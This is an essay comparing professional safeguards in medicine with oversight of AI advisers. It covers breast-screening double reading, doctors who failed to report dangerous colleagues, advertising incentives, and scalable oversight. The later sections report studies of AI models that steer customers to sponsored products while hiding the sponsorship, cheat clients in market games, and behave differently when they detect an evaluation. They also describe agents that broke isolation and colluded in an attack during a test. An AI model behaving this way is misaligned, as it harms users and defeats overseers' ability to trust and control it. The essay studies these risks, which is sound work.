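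Letting the second reader of a mammogram see the first reader's verdict makes their errors less independent. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used records of more than a million English women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. Many English centres do not send a case to an arbiter if both readers agree, so a second reader who goes along with the first can also remove that check.

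In England, hiding the first reader's decision from the second made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger benefit, with screening detecting 83% of cancers when the readers worked separately and 76% when the second could see the first's decision. Neither study assigned the method at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

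### Readers with help from AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could do some of the second reader's work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that radiologists had to finish reading the image before turning on the marks. But they could see the score from the start, so their judgement was not fully independent of the software's.

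| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including the figures on cancers diagnosed between screenings. These figures show that replacing many second readings with AI did not appreciably increase missed cancers. It may not have reduced them either, since the difference between 1.55 and 1.76 could easily be chance.

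In the trial, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed before the next screening. Many of the other extra cancers might have appeared later, and some might never have caused trouble. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its results also can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from that of its marks.

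AI may be useful as a second reader partly because it makes different mistakes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared two human readers with one human reader paired with a Google AI system, using old British mammograms. The human and the AI flagged 231 cancers that the two humans missed, and missed 40 that the two humans flagged. These figures are from before arbitration, and some of the cancers were not diagnosed until three years later.

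In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked 22 readers to arbitrate in pairs. Before arbitration, the human and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two humans. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%.

The arbiters dismissed many false alarms, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. In 36 of the 84, the AI had not marked the right place, which partly excuses the arbiters. But in another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still dismissed the warning. A checker who notices more than the people making the final decision helps only if they can tell when the checker is right.

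Google developed the AI system, and Google employees helped write both studies. Both studies used old mammograms, so the arbiters knew their decisions would not affect any patient.

### Do doctors report bad colleagues?

Disagreeing with a colleague about a mammogram is part of a radiologist's job, but reporting a colleague as dangerous is much harder. In *Professionalism in Medicine* (2007), a national survey of American doctors, Campbell, Regan and colleagues found that 96% thought doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues. But 45% of those who had encountered such a colleague had at least once failed to report one.

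DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed 1,891 American doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (2010). Of these doctors, 17% knew directly of a colleague in their own workplace who was unfit to practise, and 67% of that group had reported the colleague. The most common reason for not reporting was a belief that someone else was dealing with the problem. Others thought nothing would happen or feared retaliation.

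If experts reported two thirds of the faults that only they had noticed, the two radiologists with independent errors would let through 4% of tumours instead of 1%. The real loss may be greater, because doctors were describing their own conduct and may have made it sound better than it was. They also couldn't report colleagues whose bad work they had never seen.

### Farid Fata's chemotherapy patients

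Farid Fata owned a large cancer practice in Michigan and profited from the drugs he gave there. He gave needless infusions or injections to 553 patients and submitted about $34 million in fraudulent claims, according to the US Department of Justice's 2015 announcement of his sentence. Some of the patients did not have cancer. They could hardly discover this themselves, because chemotherapy makes healthy people ill too.

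In 2010 Angela Swantek, a cancer nurse, visited Fata's practice for a job interview and saw staff giving chemotherapy incorrectly. She complained to the state, which told her the next year that it had found no violation. Fata kept practising until the summer of 2013, when one of his patients broke her leg just after her first chemotherapy. Soe Maunglay, a cancer doctor who worked for Fata, saw her in hospital, read her records and realised that she did not have cancer.

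Maunglay told the practice manager, George Karadsheh, who went to the federal authorities. Agents arrested Fata within weeks. He pleaded guilty in 2014 and received a 45-year sentence. Maunglay had the expertise and, on that occasion, the records he needed. He also took a considerable risk by exposing his employer.

### Ian Paterson's breast operations

The English surgeon Ian Paterson treated patients in a public hospital and in private ones, where he earned a fee for each operation. He exaggerated or invented the cancer risk of some private patients, who then had surgery. In the public hospital, he often left breast tissue behind when he performed mastectomies, which could allow the cancer to return.

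Paterson's public hospital colleagues could recognise an incomplete mastectomy, and they raised concerns in 2003 and again in 2007. Ian Kennedy's 2013 review of the hospital trust's response found that managers had treated the matter largely as a confidential staff problem rather than as a danger to patients. At the end of 2007 the trust told Paterson to stop the incomplete mastectomies but let him keep operating, and he worked until 2011. In 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding ten patients, and he is serving a 20-year sentence.

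In 2020, the official inquiry led by Graham James called the health system "dysfunctional at almost every level" in keeping patients safe. It found failings in the team meetings that should have reviewed Paterson's cases, and asked the hospital regulator to check that such meetings worked. His public hospital colleagues also had more difficulty detecting his needless private operations, because they did not normally see those patients or their records.

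### Christopher Duntsch's spinal surgery

Fata and Paterson profited from needless treatment, but Christopher Duntsch, a spinal surgeon in Dallas, seems to have been grossly incompetent. He operated on 38 patients in about two years. Most suffered serious harm, and two died, according to Laura Beil's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018), published by ProPublica.

Duntsch resigned from his first Dallas hospital in 2012, after one of the deaths. The hospital did not report him to the national database of disciplinary actions, and gave him a letter saying it had not restricted or suspended him. Another hospital then let him operate before it had finished checking his record. There he maimed a patient, Mary Efurd, and the second death followed another of his operations.

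Robert Henderson, the surgeon who tried to repair Efurd's spine, was so shocked by what he found that he wondered whether Duntsch was an impostor. He complained to the Texas Medical Board that summer, and another surgeon, Randall Kirby, also pressed for action. The board did not suspend Duntsch's licence until June 2013, and he kept operating in the meantime.

In 2017 a jury convicted Duntsch of injuring Efurd and sentenced him to life in prison. Surgeons testified about his earlier operations as well as Efurd's, which helped prosecutors argue that he knew he was likely to harm her. A patient could tell the jury that she could no longer walk, but jurors needed another surgeon to explain that this was not an ordinary complication. A Texas appeals court upheld the verdict in *Duntsch v. State* (2018).

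Swantek, Maunglay, Henderson and colleagues of Paterson all recognised dangers that patients could not. Employers and regulators often failed to act on their warnings, and Fata was arrested only after Karadsheh took his concerns outside the practice. The doctors they worried about are famous because someone eventually stopped them, so these cases can't show how often colleagues prevent harm early or fail to notice it at all.

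## Which professional safeguards apply to AI advisers

Courts sent Fata, Paterson and Duntsch to prison, but they cannot imprison a chatbot. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions. People already ask them about symptoms, contracts and savings. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites industry surveys in which 62% to 74% of younger Americans used such programs to manage their money. The company that runs a model, rather than the model itself, earns money from the advice and decides how the model behaves.

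### Who pays for the answer

An AI company can charge a subscription, charge for each use or sell advertising. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does all three, and each source of revenue gives it an incentive that human experts also face.

| How the company earns | What one more answer does for it | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | Costs computing power and brings in nothing | A doctor who gets a fixed sum per patient |
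| Charge for each use | Brings in a fee | A lawyer who bills by the hour |
| Advertising | Makes room for another ad | A broker whom the fund company pays |

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that the more expensive plans remain free of ads.

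OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers and are always labeled, but users have only the company's word that ads and answers are kept separate. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the arrangement resembles that of a country where doctors don't sell the drugs they prescribe. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented system that lets advertisers bid for a place inside the answer.

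OpenAI has already relaxed its rules on where ads may appear. It first proposed to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, a commitment that the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) criticised as vague. In April 2026 it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. A spokesperson said such ads would appear only in limited cases, such as general questions about diet or budgeting. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the rules between March and August, and a law would be much harder to change that often.

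Like advertising, training can bias AI advisers. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models within days because the updated model flattered users too much. The Indian insurance agents who went along with a customer's mistaken preference had a similar incentive to agree.

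### Would a model favour a sponsor?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as travel agents. Standing instructions hidden from the customer encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. When the customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between two flights: a sponsored one and another that cost a little over half as much.

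Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second test, the customer had already named the flight he wanted, but most models usually brought up the sponsored one. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but models that mentioned the sponsored flight omitted the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least likely to promote the expensive flight, omitted it 98% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan in 71% of cases.

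The models responded less consistently to the size of the airline's commission than to the customer's wealth. A surgeon's advice may change with his fee because he keeps it, but these models kept no commission and seem to have been following a hint from the company deploying them. A better instruction helped with many models, but when Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer, it mostly recommended the sponsored flight even more often.

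These results show how readily a model helps a business steer customers, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers. Developers have also since replaced several of the models tested.

Customers can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the tests on twelve models and found that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the bias towards sponsors in all of them, except when the products were harmful. This makes sense, because a table helps customers compare options, such as flights by price, but can't show a borrower that she shouldn't borrow at all.

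People who don't know they need protection may be easy to steer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

| How the seller promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Readers' accuracy at naming the promoted books |
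|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what readers chose. Disclosure protected them little better than it had the students who guessed the value of coins in a jar. The steering did little obvious harm, since readers in every group were about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar. But readers know their own taste in books, and a patient choosing a treatment has less knowledge with which to judge a persuasive chatbot's advice.

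### Language models as experts and clients

Erlei used the market game that Dulleck and colleagues had given to students, but ran it for only one round. In one version, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role. No client bought anything in any of the simulated markets when there was neither liability nor verifiability. Adding verifiability alone did not help, but every client bought when there was liability.

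The clients had good reason to stay away. Unless told to care about fairness or total earnings, the model experts planned to give everyone the cheap treatment or charge them for the expensive one whenever the rules allowed it. Human experts Erlei recruited online were more honest, though about 30% planned to cheat at least one client. Without either rule, markets made up only of people achieved 61% of the possible gains, compared with 37% when human clients faced model experts told to maximise their own earnings. With liability, both kinds of market achieved 84%.

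Erlei then let human experts delegate their decisions to the model and choose its objective. Most experts delegated, and a small majority of those who did chose an objective that took the client's earnings into account. The table shows how clients responded when neither liability nor verifiability applied.

| | Objective hidden from clients | Objective disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Clients choosing a model that maximised the expert's earnings | 53% | 11% |
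| Clients choosing a model that maximised total earnings | 20% | 58% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 52% | 74% |

Disclosure worked better here than with the jars of coins because clients learned the adviser's objective and could choose a different adviser. They could also rely on the disclosure, since Erlei made sure that the model had received the objective they saw. A patient cannot check what instructions a clinic has given its chatbot. Experts would also have a reason not to disclose their instructions, because experts in the experiment earned the most with a selfish model whose objective was secret.

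In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, GPT-5.1, and let each group play for 16 rounds. Prices fell and most clients began to buy, but experts kept cheating. The table shows how often experts chose the cheap treatment for a client with the big problem, in markets with neither rule.

| What the experts' instructions told them to care about | Clients could not recognise experts | Clients could recognise experts |
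|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| Their own earnings | 100% | 100% |
| Fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Total earnings | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Human students in 2011 | 73% | 64% |

Reputation had little effect on cheating, and its effect on clients' earnings was inconsistent. When experts had no set objective, clients who could recognise them earned more. When experts pursued their own earnings, clients who could recognise them earned a total of $55, less than the $102 they would have made by never buying. The model clients mostly looked for low prices and did not account for experts' incentives to cheat. Telling experts to maximise total earnings made them honest, but they charged so little that they lost money, so a business would be unlikely to keep using that instruction.

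These games show that one sentence in a prompt can determine whether a model cheats, and that another model may not punish the cheating. They can't show how often a medical chatbot would mislead patients. The prompts told the models to pretend to be participants, find a strategy and stay in character. They called the two sides Player A and Player B, and nothing in them suggested a patient or a professional duty. Each study used only one model. The points were worth nothing to the model, so "selfish" describes its instructions and behaviour, not a motive like a dentist's wish for a fee.

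### Training a professional conscience

If a single sentence can make GPT-5.1 treat clients fairly, thorough training might do so more reliably. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution*, a description of the character it hopes to give them. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways its position differs. The standards resemble those in many professional codes and include working carefully when nobody will check, giving honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Businesses that use Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the basic interests of the people it is talking to.

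Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with an employee is imperfect, since Claude receives no pay and cannot resign. A company has far more influence over a model's character than a medical school has over a student's. It can use that influence to train the model to put users first, but also to put sponsors first.

Little independent evidence exists yet on how well this training works. Anthropic released Claude 4.5 Opus about two months before it published the constitution. The model's record in the flight tests was mixed, since a conscientious travel agent would have mentioned the sponsorship. Anthropic also writes the standards, trains the model and sells it. Friedman made much the same objection to professions that control their own licensing.

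### Duties of loyalty and licences for software

Under American law, a doctor whose advice to a patient falls below the profession's standards may have to pay damages, but an author who publishes the same advice in a book usually does not. The legal scholar Claudia Haupt argues in *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) that the rules on professional advice exist to protect clients who depend on knowledge they lack, and considers how to extend that protection to advice from machines. A company can try to avoid such rules by calling its chatbot a source of general information. Financial advisers have similarly arranged their work so that they don't meet the Labor Department's 1975 test for who counts as a fiduciary.

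Automated investment services that register with the SEC owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as registered human advisers. It is much less clear what the maker of a general chatbot owes a user who asks which fund to buy.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed a broader duty, under which online companies would owe loyalty to the people whose data they hold, much as doctors and lawyers owe it to their patients and clients. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of these companies already owe a duty to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users. An AI company that depends on advertising would face the same conflict. Banning sponsored medical advice might therefore protect patients better than a general promise of loyalty, just as banning gifts from drug companies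 is safer than trusting doctors to resist them.

State laws so far mostly stop software from posing as a professional. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use them for tasks such as paperwork. California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician. Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify any advertisements they show.

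Other proposals would let software practise medicine. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) suggests licensing clinical AI much as doctors are licensed. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI systems prescribe drugs if the state and the federal drug regulator had approved the systems. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions, with doctors checking its early decisions.

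An examination would reveal even less about a model than about a medical student. The model's training data may have included the questions, and a correct answer does not show what the model would recommend when a sponsor is paying. Supervised practice would be a better test. But a doctor's licence covers the same person for decades, while a company can replace a model within months. The update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how much a model's conduct can change between versions, so a licence would have to cover a particular version and lapse when the company changed it.

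### Who would pick the auditor?

Governments and AI companies have also turned to outside auditors. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

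Evaluators inside an AI company could examine its training methods and internal tests, which outsiders rarely see. But Arthur Andersen's auditors had offices in Enron's building, and working there did not make them more willing to confront Enron. If an AI company can choose its evaluators, set their pay and end the arrangement, they will have the same reason to be lenient as Andersen's auditors had.

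State legislators have also taken up outside audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The California bill, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. A register would help exclude incompetent auditors, but pollution auditors in Gujarat were dishonest despite being certified. As in the Gujarat experiment, a central fund could pay the evaluators. AI companies would contribute to the fund, and a regulator would choose the evaluators. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, which would be easier than rechecking a factory's emissions.

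The purpose of the audit matters too. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot helps with weapons or cyberattacks may never notice that it recommends unnecessary insurance.

### Identical patients and repeated mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues had to send their patient to 180 dentists one at a time. Wu and colleagues gave each model the same request 100 times in each version of their test, and the versions differed in little except the customer's apparent wealth. With enough tests of this kind, a developer could detect a bias too small to find in any study of dentists. The developer could then correct the model for all users within days, while retraining a country's dentists would take years.

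This advantage is smaller if the model can tell when someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves better during tests would mislead its evaluators, much as KPMG misled its inspectors after obtaining their list of audits. Evaluators can make tests harder to detect by copying real conversations, just as the fieldworkers in Johannesburg imitated ordinary patients.

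A model's faults also reach far more people than a bad doctor's. Fata had hundreds of victims. OpenAI reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so a fault that affected one user in 10,000 would reach more than 120,000 people in a week. People who consult the same model can all receive the same bad advice, while patients who see different dentists have a chance of finding a better one.

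Unlike a dentist, a model has no licence, income or liberty to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada eventually had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. That mistake was easy to prove because anyone could compare the chatbot's promise with the airline's real policy. A saver who buys an unsuitable fund on a chatbot's advice may never discover the mistake. If the advice cost each of those 120,000 people $50, they would lose $6 million in total, but few would sue over $50 unless a lawyer brought a class action.

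## Checking an AI adviser that no human can match

A lawyer bringing that class action would need an expert witness to explain why the chatbot's advice was bad. If the chatbot gave better advice than any human expert, the lawyer might find nobody who could tell. The same problem could disable most of the safeguards that professions use. The argument runs as follows:

- Licensing boards, courts, auditors and customers can keep an expert honest only if someone can recognise bad work.
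- No human can recognise the bad work of an adviser that surpasses every human.
- The only judges left are other AI systems, which may make the same mistakes or pursue the same aims.
- Nobody can therefore reliably check such an adviser.

Some safeguards work even when no one can recognise bad advice. To enforce a ban on gifts or sponsored recommendations, an official only has to notice the gift or sponsorship. But such bans don't prevent bad advice that results from a model's mistakes, or from training that gave the model an aim its users don't share.

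### Can human experts still judge AI's work?

Human experts can still reject some ambitious work by AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the model Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers. It had six days and a $3,000 budget for its own running costs, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the model's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. One reviewer complained that the model had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

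These judges had spent months on the same questions, which few reviewers have. Kirgis and colleagues mention that two committees reviewing the same submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Above all, the model was worse at this research than they were, so the experiment can't show whether they would notice a better researcher's mistakes.

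Mathematicians are closer to that situation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written largely by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also corrected 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems itself, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), experts found the error in the withdrawn papers.

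Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reviewers are struggling to understand the manuscripts and to get through so many of them. One mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

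In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one of the results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had simplified his work. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Optimists reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People who could never solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is correct. Similarly, mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae.

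The most impressive example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it after running several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

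The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. Mathematicians can be confident in an answer that none of them had found and none can yet fully explain, which is a counterexample to the claim that humans cannot check work beyond their own ability.

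But a Lean proof establishes only the exact statement at the top of the file, and someone has to check that it is the right one. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. After the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof established a weak kind of existence, which the rules of the million-dollar prize for this problem specifically exclude. A human can usually read the statement, though, which is far shorter than the proof.

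The written explanation can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative when x is 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

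Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But a client who receives a correct recommendation with a false explanation could easily go wrong by applying the explanation to a different case.

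Few clients ask questions that a mathematical proof can settle. A computer can check the arithmetic in a pension forecast, but it can't prove that a tooth needs a crown, because nobody can write down a complete set of rules for predicting what will happen to the tooth.

### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

When a proof is impossible, a client could ask another AI system for a second opinion. This helps less if both systems tend to miss the same things, as can happen with two radiologists reading the same mammogram. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Together, the ten were about as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

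A standard formula gives almost the same result. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges, which is about 3.5 for ten judges and a correlation of 0.21. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five, so adding more of them soon becomes pointless.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that errors were correlated across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But an investor who consulted all three models would have gained little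 from the second and third.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continued, AI checkers would become less independent of the models they check as people came to need them more. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about how the best current models err when they give advice.

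Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also favour models that resemble them. In one case, a Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers knew the right answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured similar models, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

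Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers, to find the mistakes the judges share. This is sensible for today's models, but for questions beyond human ability, trusted answers can come only from a proof or a later event.

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the model's own AI reviewer rejected its papers in every round of revision and raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. A more lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the model cited that favorable verdict in its final reports.

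Checkers could also cooperate with the system they are checking. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described in August 2026 how OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that running many separate copies of a model doesn't guarantee that they will act independently. It doesn't show that an AI auditor would cover up for an AI adviser, because none of the agents had the job of checking the others.

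### Debate before a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Supporters of this method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who doesn't know the subject can still follow the exchange. Courts rely on the same hope when jurors hear opposing expert witnesses.

Early experiments with debate were promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

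A patient with a superhuman adviser may have all the facts and still not understand them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing one AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. But when they already had all the information, they did not consistently do better after a debate than when answering alone.

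In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debates between AIs improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with advice from a single AI. The gain was smaller for people who started out sceptical of mainstream views.

A dishonest debater can also defeat the method by making an argument too long to check. It might divide a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, and the judge can't tell its objection from an unfounded objection to a sound argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules that would prevent this under certain assumptions, but their result is mathematical and doesn't show how real models would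 behave. No rules can help if both debaters have made the same mistake, because neither will point it out.

### Extending trust one step at a time

People might be able to check the most capable model indirectly, by checking a model slightly better than themselves, using it to check a slightly better one, and so on. Methods that let weaker judges supervise a more capable AI system, known as scalable oversight, often rely on such a chain. But the chain fails if any check fails. If each check works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten works only about 60% of the time.

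Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled such chains in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to supervise and the other tries to escape supervision, and measured how results changed with each side's general ability. They expressed ability as an Elo rating, the system used in chess, where a 400-point advantage gives a player odds of about ten to one of winning. When the final system was 400 points above the first supervisor, they predicted that the chain would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time in a game about hidden flaws in computer code. The figures for the other two games were similarly low, and all four fell as the gap widened.

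These predictions extrapolate from games, where one side always tries to deceive the other. An adviser with no wish to deceive would be easier to supervise, but supervisors can't assume that they have such an adviser.

Results from training are more encouraging. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues used small models to train larger ones on 15 language tasks. The small models, which had already been trained on the tasks, got 79.2% of the answers right, while the larger models started at 75.1%. After training on the small models' answers, the larger models outperformed them, getting 82.5% right. Training on correct answers would have raised this to 86.3%.

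A weaker teacher can therefore improve a stronger student, though the students here missed about a third of the possible gain. They gained most on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues could measure this because they knew the right answers, but a human teaching a superhuman model often would not know them.

### Judging advice by its results

Clients can sometimes judge an adviser by what happens to people who follow the advice, without understanding the reasoning behind it. A single patient learns little this way, but a health service can compare many patients. Suppose it randomly assigns them to two AI dentists, and one recommends half as many crowns as the other. If both groups' teeth last equally well, many of the extra crowns were unnecessary, even though no patient would have noticed the overtreatment.

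Such comparisons need many patients. If 10% of patients do badly with one adviser and 11% with the other, researchers would need about 15,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot may advise that many people in minutes, which is more than a human dentist will ever treat.

The table shows what the different methods could contribute to some ordinary and less ordinary decisions.

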